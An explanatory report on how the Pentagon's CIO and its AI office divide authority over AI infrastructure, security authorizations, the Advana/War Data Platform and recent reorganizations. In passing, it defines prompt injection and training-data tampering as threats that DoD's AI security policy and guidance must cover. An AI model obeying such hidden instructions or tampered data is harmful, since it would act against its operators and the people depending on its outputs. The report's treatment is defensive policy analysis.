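# How the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer and its Chief Digital and AI Office Divide Responsibility for AI Infrastructure and Security

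## The two offices and the sources of their authority

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, splits responsibility for department-wide artificial intelligence (AI) between two offices. The Chief Information Officer (CIO) leads on information systems, networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which also refers to the office) leads on data, AI policy and AI adoption. On 13 November 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office.

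Both offices are part of the Secretary of Defense's staff, and both make policy for DoD's components, which include the military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies. Kirsten Davies was CIO in April 2026, when the office announced appointments to her senior team on its news page (DoW CIO, 2026). A tool such as GenAI.mil, the portal through which DoD personnel use commercial generative AI models, involves both offices. The CDAO runs the portal, and the CIO sets the rules for the networks that carry it. A system on those networks needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a responsible official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running it. Reciprocity means that one part of DoD accepts another's security assessment or authorization instead of repeating the work.

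### Statutes, directives, instructions and memos

Four kinds of document determine what each official may decide. One is the statute, an act of Congress that no one in DoD can set aside. DoD issues the other three, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) contains the rules for them.

A directive establishes policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities. With a narrow exception, only the Secretary or the deputy secretary can approve one. A chartering directive, or charter, sets out a senior official's duties, relationships and powers. An instruction, which ranks below a directive, also establishes policy, but a Principal Staff Assistant (a senior official who advises the Secretary on a field) approves it. These officials can approve instructions only within the fields their charters assign them.

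Memos are harder to place among the sources of authority. The Secretary or deputy secretary can set policy by memo without the rounds of comment and legal review that a directive requires. Principal Staff Assistants can issue a weaker version, the directive-type memorandum, but only for urgent matters, and it lapses after two years unless they obtain an extension.

A deputy secretary's memo can take effect the day it is signed, but a directive takes months. On the department's own timetable, a new or reissued directive takes at least 160 working days once it is drafted, and a substantive change to an existing one takes at least 98. Deputy secretaries have used memos to create the CDAO and later to move it. The office's charter came almost three years after the memo that created it.

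### The reporting line, 2018 to 2024

DoD initially made AI the CIO's responsibility. It set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the CIO on 27 June 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The center was to coordinate DoD AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year and to run some large efforts of its own, in fields such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief.

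Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, created the CDAO by a memo of 8 December 2021. She filled in the details on 1 February 2022, the day the office opened, in a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The new official reported to Hicks, and through her to the Secretary. The office took in four organizations:

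- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists
- the office of the Chief Data Officer, the official whom federal law makes responsible for an agency's data management
- the team behind Advana, a data analytics platform that had grown up under the department's comptroller

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the Chief Data Officer to report through the CIO, and a memo could not change that requirement. Hicks therefore moved the Chief Data Officer's staff to the CDAO and "operationally aligned" the officer with it, but kept the formal reporting line through the CIO. She also told the CDAO to draft legislation that would let the Chief Data Officer report to the CDAO. She chose John Sherman, then the CIO, as acting CDAO, so one person headed both offices at the start.

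Hicks had asked for a draft charter by 1 June 2022. The charter she approved, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024 as DoD Directive 5105.89. It absorbed and cancelled four earlier memos, including a February 2022 memo that distinguished the CDAO's role from those of the CIO and other senior officials. That memo let the CDAO request waivers from other officials' rules and set a deadline for those officials to respond. The CDAO seems to have lost this power, as the charter has no such clause. Under the charter, the CDAO works to remove barriers to adoption "in coordination with other senior officials".

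### The two charters side by side

The CIO's charter is ten years older. The Department of Defense issued it as Directive 5144.02, *DoD Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO)*, on 21 November 2014, and a revision in September 2017 only updated titles and references.

| | CIO (Directive 5144.02) | CDAO (Directive 5105.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Information technology, networks, cybersecurity, radio spectrum, navigation and timing | Adoption of data, analytics and AI |
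| Role under federal law | Agency Chief Information Officer | Chief Data Officer |
| Reports to | The Secretary, directly | The Secretary, directly |
| Has control over | The director of the Defense Information Systems Agency | A principal deputy, an acquisition executive and any posts the CDAO creates |
| Chairs | DoD CIO Executive Board | CDAO Council |

The CIO directs an entire agency, and the CDAO has its own authority to make purchases, but their charters grant power in nearly identical terms. Each official may exercise, within the assigned field, all the authority of the Secretary that law or executive order does not reserve to the Secretary alone. Neither official outranks the other on paper, so the division of authority between them depends heavily on where the boundary between their fields lies.

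The charters do not sharply separate the two offices' responsibilities for AI infrastructure. The CIO prescribes IT standards for all of DoD and is supposed to eliminate duplicate systems, applications and infrastructure. The CDAO helps components build AI by "identifying, supporting, and accelerating the use of infrastructure, platforms, tools, and services". A shared computing platform for AI fits both descriptions. The CIO's charter does not resolve the overlap, since it predates the CDAO by seven years and does not mention AI. It includes only a general requirement that other senior officials coordinate with the CIO on matters that affect the CIO's field, and the CDAO's charter requires the same coordination with the CDAO.

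### Three clauses that tie the CDAO to the CIO

Three clauses in the CDAO's charter deal with the CIO in particular.

The CDAO "informs" the CIO's certification of the components' IT budgets on matters of data, analytics and AI. The CIO's charter provides only that the CIO will "review and provide recommendations" on budget requests, so the power to certify budgets comes from elsewhere. The two charters therefore do not cover all of the CIO's powers.

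Under the second clause, which concerns security, the CDAO informs the CIO of the "unique security measures" that officials need to assess and authorize data, analytics and AI capabilities. In effect, the CDAO supplies AI-specific expertise, and the CIO remains in charge of the policy by which officials grant an ATO. In line with this division, the CIO's online library, DoW CIO, holds the instruction on managing security risk, a memo on reciprocity and a guide to tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI.

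Under the third, the CDAO "coordinates" with the CIO on data policies that affect information and records the CIO is responsible for. The CIO directs DoD's records management program, so a CDAO rule on how long to keep a dataset, for instance, could easily conflict with that program.

On budgets and security, the charter says that the CDAO "informs" the responsible official, who still makes the decision. For example, if the CDAO advises that an Army budget request would pay for an AI platform that DoD already has, the CIO can certify the budget anyway, and nothing in this clause lets the CDAO stop it. A requirement for the CDAO's approval would let it block the budget. The charter uses stronger verbs elsewhere. The CDAO "authorizes" intelligence components to provide data services for department-wide use, and "exercises authority, direction, and control" over a deputy.

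"Coordinates" is somewhat stronger. When one office drafts an instruction, the Department of War's rules let the offices it affects formally object, or "nonconcur". The drafting office must try to resolve the objection. If it fails, it can still proceed, but must present both sides of the disagreement to the official who will approve the document. The CIO and the CDAO can therefore each have their objections to the other's policies considered, but ordinarily cannot block those policies. The exception is a "joint approval" instruction, which is used for subjects that substantially cross the fields of more than one Principal Staff Assistant and must be signed by all of those concerned.

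It is unclear whether the CDAO is still a Principal Staff Assistant. Hicks gave it that status in 2022 and the charter repeats the title, but the list of current Principal Staff Assistants in the January 2026 rules includes the CIO and the under secretaries and omits the CDAO. The omission may mean little, because the list is based on a 2010 directive that predates the office. If it is deliberate, an under secretary would presumably have to sign a new instruction on AI.

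### The move of August 2025

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also DoD's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reported that Michael's office took over "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO. Feinberg's stated aims included a single chain for AI strategy, development and implementation, and closer links between research and operational use.

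Former officials objected at once. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) that when leaders take away an office's direct line to the Secretary or deputy secretary, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." He also worried that Feinberg's memo did not mention the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had been testing and fielding its technology. Michael Horowitz, a former DoD policy official, thought the move could work only if AI was already so well established in the services that it no longer needed a powerful central office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also warned that placing the office under research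 and development would signal to the military that AI was not ready for use.

Officials answered that the change would add no layers of review and would move AI "from laboratory to battlefield" faster. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's (CDAO) *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) makes the same case in its title. Nine months later, Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivery. Responding to the fear that the change had lowered AI's standing, he said, "if anything, I think it's made it more prominent."

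Mapes helps run the office and gave no delivery times from before and after the move, so his statement is weak evidence about speed. The CDAO did launch GenAI.mil after the move. But Pete Hegseth, the Secretary, was pressing for AI during the same months, notably in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 memo, and it is hard to separate the effect of his backing from that of the new reporting line. His backing does weaken Shanahan's main objection, because an office that the Secretary has put in charge of his AI projects does not look like a low priority, whatever the organization chart suggested in August 2025. The office also had problems before the move. DefenseScoop described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff in the preceding months, and DoD's Inspector General was already reviewing the office.

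The critics have a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that this arrangement "impeded its influence", and in the authorization act for fiscal year 2024 Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider the same for the CDAO. Hegseth has moved in the opposite direction. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a structure under Michael's leadership that includes the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, the latter "operationally aligned" with him. Shanahan was milder this time, telling Breaking Defense in an email that he liked the rationale but expected friction because the lines between the organizations were blurring.

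The move ended the rough equality between the CDAO and the CIO. Under the CIO's charter, the CIO reports directly to the Secretary, while the CDAO now reports to an under secretary. A CDAO who loses an argument with the CIO has to persuade Michael to take it further. This could weaken the CDAO's position, or strengthen it if Michael is willing to press the case, since he has more influence than the CDAO alone.

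The charter as approved in 2024 does not match this arrangement, because it has the CDAO reporting directly to the Secretary. Feinberg's memo left the charter in place and asked Michael to recommend updates. DefenseScoop reported a deadline of 120 days, which would have been 12 December 2025, while Breaking Defense reported three months. Federal News Network's May 2026 article does not mention a revised charter, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the article was about other things.

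### The renaming of November 2026

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. DoD complied on 13 November by renaming the CDAO and giving it a logo, new social media accounts and the web address SI.mil, as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's programs, solicitations and partnerships were to continue without interruption, and the announcement included no new powers or change in reporting line.

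*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the new term does not change existing federal rules on AI unless Congress legislates. For example, the CDAO's duties as Chief Data Officer come from a statute, which an executive order on vocabulary cannot amend. The term also does not mark a technical milestone, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities.

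By late November, the leadership page of the office's redesigned website listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and Mapes. Earlier versions had named more people. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was directing the Maven Smart System, the office's main software for command and control, or provide a current organization chart. A company or member of Congress trying to find out who is responsible for a particular AI program now has less information than before the office was renamed.

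## What counts as infrastructure, and what auditors found

Kathleen Hicks used the word "infrastructure" in different ways in two memos of 1 February 2022. In the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she wrote that the CIO would "continue to lead on core infrastructure, including cybersecurity, cloud, transport, and networks". The CDAO would help set requirements for that infrastructure and make policy for the data, analytics and AI that used it. In the other memo, on the CDAO's functions within the department, she told the office to "create enabling digital infrastructure and services" for components developing and deploying AI. She did not define "core infrastructure" or "enabling digital infrastructure and services".

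A cloud-based AI platform falls under both offices. Suppose the CDAO builds one on which an Army team can clean data, train a model and run it. The platform runs on servers, storage and network connections that DoD rents from a commercial provider. The CIO leads on these because they are cloud and networks. The tools the Army team works with clearly exist to enable AI. Databases, user sign-on and pools of the specialized processors that train models sit between these two layers. Cloud providers sell them as part of the cloud, but the CDAO could reasonably call them enabling infrastructure. DoD pays twice if both offices buy them, and the Army team doesn't know whose standards to follow if the offices set different ones.

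### The 2022 hearing

Members of Congress raised the problem within months, at a hearing on 18 May 2022. Subcommittee chairman James Langevin observed that the CIO had previously held most of the CDAO's duties, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said that the two officials' responsibilities would "persistently sit adjacent to one another" and that everyone from DoD staff to foreign allies needed to know which official did what.

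John Sherman, who still headed both offices, repeated the division in the memos. The CIO would lead on core infrastructure, while the CDAO would provide "enterprise-level infrastructure and services" for data, analytics and AI. He did not define the boundary between them. Margaret Palmieri, his deputy at the CDAO, said much of the office's budget for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 was going to a core capability that included "the computing platform, the tools, and then the data policies". A computing platform is hard to distinguish from cloud. While Sherman held both jobs, he could settle any conflict himself, but Craig Martell was due to take over the CDAO within weeks.

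The division was clearer on buying cloud services. As CIO, Sherman took responsibility for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract through which components would buy commercial cloud services, and for the delay of its award from April to December 2022. His team was working on it with the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which the CIO controls. The CDAO was a customer, and Sherman called the contract critical for its efforts. DISA still runs DoD's main cloud contract. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that DISA was preparing to seek bids for a successor and wanted to expand the $9 billion contract beyond the four largest cloud providers.

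Langevin also asked whom the CDAO would work with in the military departments, which had CIOs but no equivalent of the CDAO. Sherman answered that the office had so far worked through those CIOs, though not all of the services' AI work went through them. In its first months, the CDAO therefore relied on both the Pentagon CIO's cloud and the CIO's contacts in the military departments.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

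By 2024, the CIO and CDAO disagreed on what "digital infrastructure" covered, particularly for cloud-based systems that include AI. Officials from both offices described the disagreement to evaluators for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024), published on 14 November. A CDAO official added that both offices were worried about overlapping responsibilities, and meeting notes confirmed this. The evaluators also interviewed officials from the office that manages DoD's internal rules and the one responsible for privacy and civil liberties, and read memos, draft policies and correspondence.

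Both sides admitted the confusion, which is good evidence that it was real. The evidence that it caused harm is much weaker, because the evaluators did not check whether the offices had built or bought the same thing twice. They also did not record how each office defined "infrastructure." They had meant to examine the CDAO's AI purchases too, but narrowed the work to strategy and policy.

The offices had begun developing a joint database to define and track AI-specific spending across DoD, which would address the risk of overlapping budgets. David Edwards, a division director in the Inspector General's office, told Federal News Network in late 2024 that his office might refer the matter to its auditors. The database could show that two offices are paying for similar platforms, but someone first has to decide how much of a shared cloud bill counts as AI spending, a question close to the original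 argument over what counts as infrastructure.

The evaluators attributed the confusion to missing policy. The CDAO's charter was more than two years late, which officials blamed on staff shortages and the amount of coordination it required. More than 60 directives, memos and other authoritative documents were still formally assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO. The draft charter and its draft companion, DoD Instruction 8410.dd, would incorporate or cancel only six of them. The CDAO had known about the backlog since at least 2022, when Palmieri told Congress that a working group was going through more than 40 foundational documents. The CIO did transfer two data-sharing policies to the CDAO in March 2024.

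John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. He disputed the finding that the office lacked an approved plan for carrying out DoD's 2023 AI strategy, saying it was already following its own guidance. He conceded that the Inspector General had made "a credible claim" that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he wanted the evaluators to write instead that DoD's "organizationally siloed structure" might be preventing components from adopting AI uniformly. The evaluators refused because they had no evidence for that claim. Turner did not contest the passage on infrastructure.

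The evaluators closed recommendation 1.a when the CDAO gave them its implementation plan. They left recommendation 1.b open until the CDAO published both the charter and the instruction, with key AI terms included.

### The charter's narrower wording

Hicks's Department of Defense charter for the CDAO took effect four days after the evaluation came out, and its wording on infrastructure is narrower than that of her 2022 memo. The CDAO now creates "enabling digital services", which the charter defines as software, digital assets such as code and data, and services such as training and technical guidance. A separate clause covers infrastructure, and under it the CDAO only identifies, supports and accelerates its use.

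The drafters may have settled the dispute in the CIO's favor, so that the CIO provides infrastructure and the CDAO provides software that runs on it. Another clause fits this reading, since it requires the CDAO to use existing systems and facilities where possible "to avoid duplication".

There are reasons to doubt it, though. The charter also replaced the Defense Digital Service's charter, so "digital services" may simply have come from that organization. "Software" is broad enough to cover a data platform, including much of the disputed layer between rented servers and AI tools. And the charter does not define "infrastructure", the term the two offices had been arguing about.

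Hicks cancelled both of her 2022 memos, including the one that named cybersecurity, cloud, transport and networks as the CIO's share. The CDAO's charter formally "incorporates" that memo but does not contain the phrase "core infrastructure". The CIO therefore has to rely on its general responsibility for information technology under its own 2014 charter, while the CDAO has lost its stated role in setting requirements for core infrastructure. The new wording makes it harder for the CDAO to argue that it should build its own infrastructure, but it does not list what belongs to the CIO. It probably helps the CIO in a dispute over plain cloud hosting, but does little to settle one over a shared pool of AI processors.

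### The missing instruction

Instruction 8410.dd was supposed to supply definitions, but it was apparently never published. In late 2024 Edwards told Federal News Network that he expected it "shortly" and that his office would close the last recommendation once it was published.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had already found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that DoD had not issued guidance clearly defining the roles of the components involved in AI. Its auditors reviewed DoD's strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. DoD agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed six.

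The seventh, on defining roles and responsibilities, is still open. In September 2024 officials told GAO that a "Capstone Directive" on roles would follow the charter. In August 2026 they were still coordinating the directive and the charter updates that Feinberg had requested in 2025, and they estimated that they would finish by April 2027. GAO does not give the directive's number, but it is probably Instruction 8410.dd, which has the same purpose. If so, the Inspector General's condition for closing recommendation 1.b is also unmet, two years after the evaluation.

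GAO asked for guidance on how the military services and other organizations collaborate on AI. DoD could publish that guidance without deciding what the CIO and the CDAO each mean by "infrastructure," so the argument over the term might continue.

One of the closed GAO recommendations called for a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared AI development environment that the CDAO inherited from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. By January 2023 officials had merged key parts of it into the Advana analytics platform, and in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that DoD had stopped supporting the original. The change left even more of the CDAO's work dependent on Advana. GAO accepted the replacements as meeting its recommendation.

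### Who answers for the War Data Platform

DoD built Advana after the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 required a department-wide data repository. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes). Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network that Advana had accumulated many tools that did not serve the whole department. According to Defense One (2025), the CDAO had already planned to split Advana in two, with one part for the urgent and often classified needs of military operations and the other for business records.

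Feinberg chose a three-way split. In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo of 9 January, he created separate teams for the core platform, now called the War Data Platform, for the financial audit and for all other applications. The resulting division looks like this:

| Layer | What it does | Who answers for it under the memo |
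|---|---|---|
| Financial applications | Support the audit of DoD's accounts | The CDAO's leadership and a program manager whom the comptroller chooses |
| Other applications | Serve all other users | The CDAO, which is to move or retire existing ones and help components connect new ones |
| Core platform | Brings data together and gives other software standardized access to it | The CDAO |
| Cloud | Provides servers, storage and connections | No one |

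The CIO's authority over the cloud comes mainly from security rules, which the CIO's office can both set and relax. Feinberg's memo mentions neither the CIO nor the cloud. Advana runs at Impact Level 5, a DoD security category for sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, according to the department's announcement of an outside review of its financial controls. In October 2023, a deputy CIO allowed the CDAO to keep using an older edition of the federal catalog of security controls for Advana, even though the newer edition had eight more controls that affect connections between systems.

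The CDAO handles day-to-day security through a contractor. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Accenture Federal Services won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform, including "ensuring robust cybersecurity". The General Services Administration awarded the contract on the CDAO's behalf. The CDAO would have to answer for a breach caused by the contractor's poor work, but the CIO would share the blame if the cause were a weak standard.

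The CDAO's responsibility is clearest for the platform, Advana, though it has disputed how far that responsibility extends. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the connections through which Advana receives non-financial data. Auditors tested 20 controls and judged 15 effective. But the CDAO had connected 78 of 387 source systems without an agreement on who was responsible for what. The access forms for 26 of the 29 users with special privileges did not support those privileges. The CDAO also lacked platform-wide checks that incoming data was complete and valid.

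A deputy under secretary for research and engineering replied for the CDAO because the office had moved under research and engineering in 2025. He or she said that the owners of the source systems were responsible for such checks, and that verifying the accuracy of their data was beyond Advana's scope. The CDAO indeed cannot know whether an aircraft maintenance record is true, but the auditors were asking for more modest measures, such as checks on formats and acceptable values and a warning to users that data might be wrong. The CDAO already ran validation checks on data from financial systems, and the auditors answered that, as "platform owner", it had to do the same for other data that entered its system. When they published the audit in May 2026, 10 of their 12 recommendations were unresolved.

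**The applications.** Feinberg put all three teams under the CDAO's leadership, but he also told the comptroller to appoint a program manager to oversee the financial team, and promised the comptroller as much independence on the platform as a military service has. In practice, the comptroller's staff seem to direct the financial team's work. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they identified 70 critical systems, used Databricks software to combine the data and used Palantir software to reconcile transactions. Their plan for a clean audit by fiscal year 2028 depends on the platform, which the CDAO controls.

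The outside review found that the platform's controls over financial reporting were well designed and effective. This is at least one result of cooperation, and the department credited the CDAO, the comptroller and the Navy for it. The finding does not contradict the Inspector General's audit, which left out financial systems.

### AI computing and classified work

In the Department of War AI strategy, signed the same day as Feinberg's memo, Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for AI computing "from datacenters to the edge", meaning from large central sites to equipment near the units that use it. DoD would draw on private investment and work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centers. He did not name an office to lead the expansion, although the next paragraph, on access to data, begins with an order to the CDAO.

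Hegseth's wording gives the CDAO the stronger claim to AI infrastructure. He told the office to unlock the "foundational enablers" of AI and listed infrastructure first among them. The CIO can argue that standards for data centers fall under its responsibility for information technology. Mapes's account suggests that neither office is in sole charge, since he told Federal News Network that the CDAO was "partnering with other stakeholders" on the infrastructure needed for future growth. If CIO rules slow the expansion, the CDAO can turn to Michael, to whom it reports. Hegseth created a board under him that can waive requirements not set by statute.

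The two offices' roles may also be converging. In an interview with Graham (2026) in *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD*, CIO Kirsten Davies described her office as shifting from a backend policy role to a "forward-leaning strategic unit." The CDAO's head, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the office was installing computing equipment, called "edge nodes," with forward-deployed units in the Middle East and linking it to the office's Maven command-and-control software. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the charter, in which the CDAO only supports the use of infrastructure.

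The two offices' responsibilities may next overlap on classified networks. In August 2026 DefenseScoop reported that near-term work on the War Data Platform would include building secure pathways between networks and expanding its infrastructure "into classified domains". Sherman had told Congress in 2022 that, as CIO, he would provide cloud services "at every classification level". DoD has not announced whether the CDAO will remain a customer by buying classified hosting through the CIO's contracts or have its own contractor build more of what it needs.

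## Who authorizes an AI tool to run on military networks

An authorizing official has to accept the security risk before an AI tool runs, regardless of which office builds or rents the hosting. This official acts for the component that operates the system and follows the CIO's rules. Like any other part of DoD, the CDAO needs an authorization to operate (ATO) for its own platforms.

### From categorization to monitoring

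The Department of Defense (DoD) uses a process called the Risk Management Framework to authorize tools to run on its networks. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), from the CIO's office, explains how to apply the framework to AI. For example, an Army logistics office would go through this process if it wanted a tool that uses a language model to search repair manuals and maintenance records.

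The office first categorizes the system by the harm it would cause if someone disclosed, altered or blocked access to the system's information. Maintenance records can reveal how many of a brigade's tanks work, so disclosing them would do serious harm. An altered repair instruction could injure a mechanic.

The category determines a baseline of security controls, such as limits on who can log in, encryption of stored data and checks on suppliers. DoD takes these controls from a catalog for national security systems, and since October 2023 it has applied the current edition to its other systems too. The Army office may adapt the baseline, but it must record each deviation in a security plan. Its engineers then put the controls in place, and assessors test them.

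If the tests reveal a severe weakness, the engineers fix it and retest the model, because a change to the server can affect how the model runs. The authorizing official then reviews the results. If severe weaknesses remain, the official can refuse the ATO or grant it with a written justification and a plan for tracking the weaknesses. If the system's owners skipped steps or lack evidence, the official can grant only an ATO with conditions.

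After an official authorizes an AI system, security staff monitor it, review its controls at least once a year and scan it again whenever they add a model. An official can accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, but has to justify this in writing and document an exception to policy.

### Why a model does not need its own ATO

The CIO's office divides an AI system into a model and an "infrastructure layer", meaning the computing, storage, network resources and managed services that host the model. The CIO and the CDAO lacked this kind of definition in their 2024 disagreement. The definition is broad, since "managed services" could include databases and user sign-on. But it was meant for security paperwork and does not assign the layer to either office.

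The infrastructure layer needs an ATO, but the model instead goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, in which developers document its source, training background, software components, security scans and test results. They add this evidence to the infrastructure's authorization package, which a security control assessor reviews before the authorizing official sees it.

This makes frequent updates feasible. Adding a model to an authorized system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but the authorizing official makes the final decision, and a change in risk should lead to a new authorization. If the Army office replaces its model with a newer version that does the same job, updating the package may be enough. If the new version can also order spare parts, an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage, so the official would have good reason to require a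 new authorization.

Reciprocity depends on the same evidence. If the Navy wants to use the Army's tool, the Army shares its package, and a Navy official checks whether the tool meets the security needs of the Navy's data, networks and intended use. The Navy can skip tests the Army has already done, but it still makes its own decision and cannot rely on evidence the Army does not share.

Reciprocity is limited for commercial cloud services. For public information, DoD accepts an authorization from FedRAMP, the government-wide program for vetting cloud services. For controlled unclassified information, a provider must also meet additional DoD controls. DISA can issue a provisional authorization on top of the FedRAMP one, and a component's official can base an ATO on that provisional authorization.

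### Which documents are in force

DoD Instruction 8510.01, dated 19 July 2022, appears to remain the governing policy. The DoW CIO library still listed it in July 2026, and the CDAO links to it from its website.

The CIO's office announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in 2025. In the announcement, Katie Arrington, who was then performing the CIO's duties, called it "a cultural shift" and emphasized automation, continuous monitoring and resilience. Reciprocity is one of its tenets. The construct was not in the CIO's library in July 2026, and an announcement does not cancel an instruction, so for now the construct probably guides how officials apply the Risk Management Framework.

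The AI tailoring guide is current but mostly advisory. The CIO's office published it in July 2024 and revised it in July 2025, adding controls to consider when assessing models. Components can choose the recommendations that suit their systems, but they cannot skip authorization. The CIO also put procedures for AI-assisted software development into effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

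The CIO's office does not name the CDAO as a co-author of the guide, but it describes the CDAO's scanning tools, so CDAO staff probably contributed information. Their charter requires them to inform the CIO about AI security measures. The two offices also planned to write joint criteria for giving AI systems a continuous ATO, which relies on constant monitoring and active cyber defense. A continuous ATO would suit AI well because models change often.

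### Security, performance and permission

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a security decision. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", according to the CIO's guide, although performance results should inform their view of the risk. AI assurance covers whether a model works as intended, and the CDAO's Department of Defense charter makes that office responsible for assurance policy and guidance. Other policies, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, determine whether DoD may use a tool for a particular purpose.

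A program that counts vehicles in drone footage might run on a well-protected server with an ATO, and so pass the security check. But if its developers trained it on desert footage, it might miss half the trucks in snow. It would then fail on assurance, which a security patch could not fix. Retraining could make it accurate enough for commanders to use in monitoring a border. If a unit then connected it to a weapon that selects its own targets, the unit would have to comply with Directive 3000.09, even if the program were as secure and accurate as before.

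A tool can also fail on security alone. An officer who pastes controlled information into a public chatbot may be using an excellent model for a permitted task, but the system has no authorization to operate (ATO) with that information.

Security and assurance overlap when an attacker tampers with training data. The CIO's guide treats this as a security threat, but testers may first notice it as poor accuracy. The guide also lists bias and drift (a model's decline as conditions change) among threats to deployed models. It leaves the CDAO and system owners to set standards for how often to monitor performance.

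The rules for approving tools that recommend targets but do not fire are less settled. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven software, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. A May 2026 subcommittee proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require DoD to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force.

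### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

In the January 2026 Department of War AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to "eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs)", testing, contracting and hiring. He may have meant either obstacles to getting an ATO or the ATO requirement itself. He also told the CDAO to work with the CIO on "rapid ATO reciprocity", in which authorizing officials accept each other's decisions, but he did not require those officials to do so or give the CDAO any of the CIO's authority.

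The larger change was the Barrier Removal Board, which Michael was to establish and convene monthly. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles. Hegseth did not specify its members or require the CIO's consent for the board to waive a CIO rule. Because the board's power comes from the Secretary, it can presumably override an instruction that the CIO approved.

The board cannot set aside the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes agency heads responsible for protecting their information and systems, including systems that contractors run for them, in proportion to the risk. The law also requires testing at least once a year. But the steps for getting an authorization to operate come mostly from executive branch policy and technical standards. The board could probably waive a duplicate test or a DoD form, but DoD would still have to protect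 the system.

It is less clear whether the board could waive an ATO altogether. CTTSO's *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, which covers projects at a DoD technology office, attributes the requirement to assess and authorize systems before operational use to both federal law and DoD policy. Some of the rules also come from outside DoD, including from the White House budget office, and a DoD board presumably cannot waive those even though they are "non-statutory". More are coming, because President Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum directed the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*.

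Congress added requirements specific to AI in the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, data leakage and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary had to review DoD's AI security practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

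The CIO's public library did not list the new policy in July 2026, a month after the deadline. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because DoD could have published the policy elsewhere, and some CIO memos are open only to cardholders. The board cannot waive the requirement to have such a policy, but it might exempt a project from a test that DoD chose to include in the policy.

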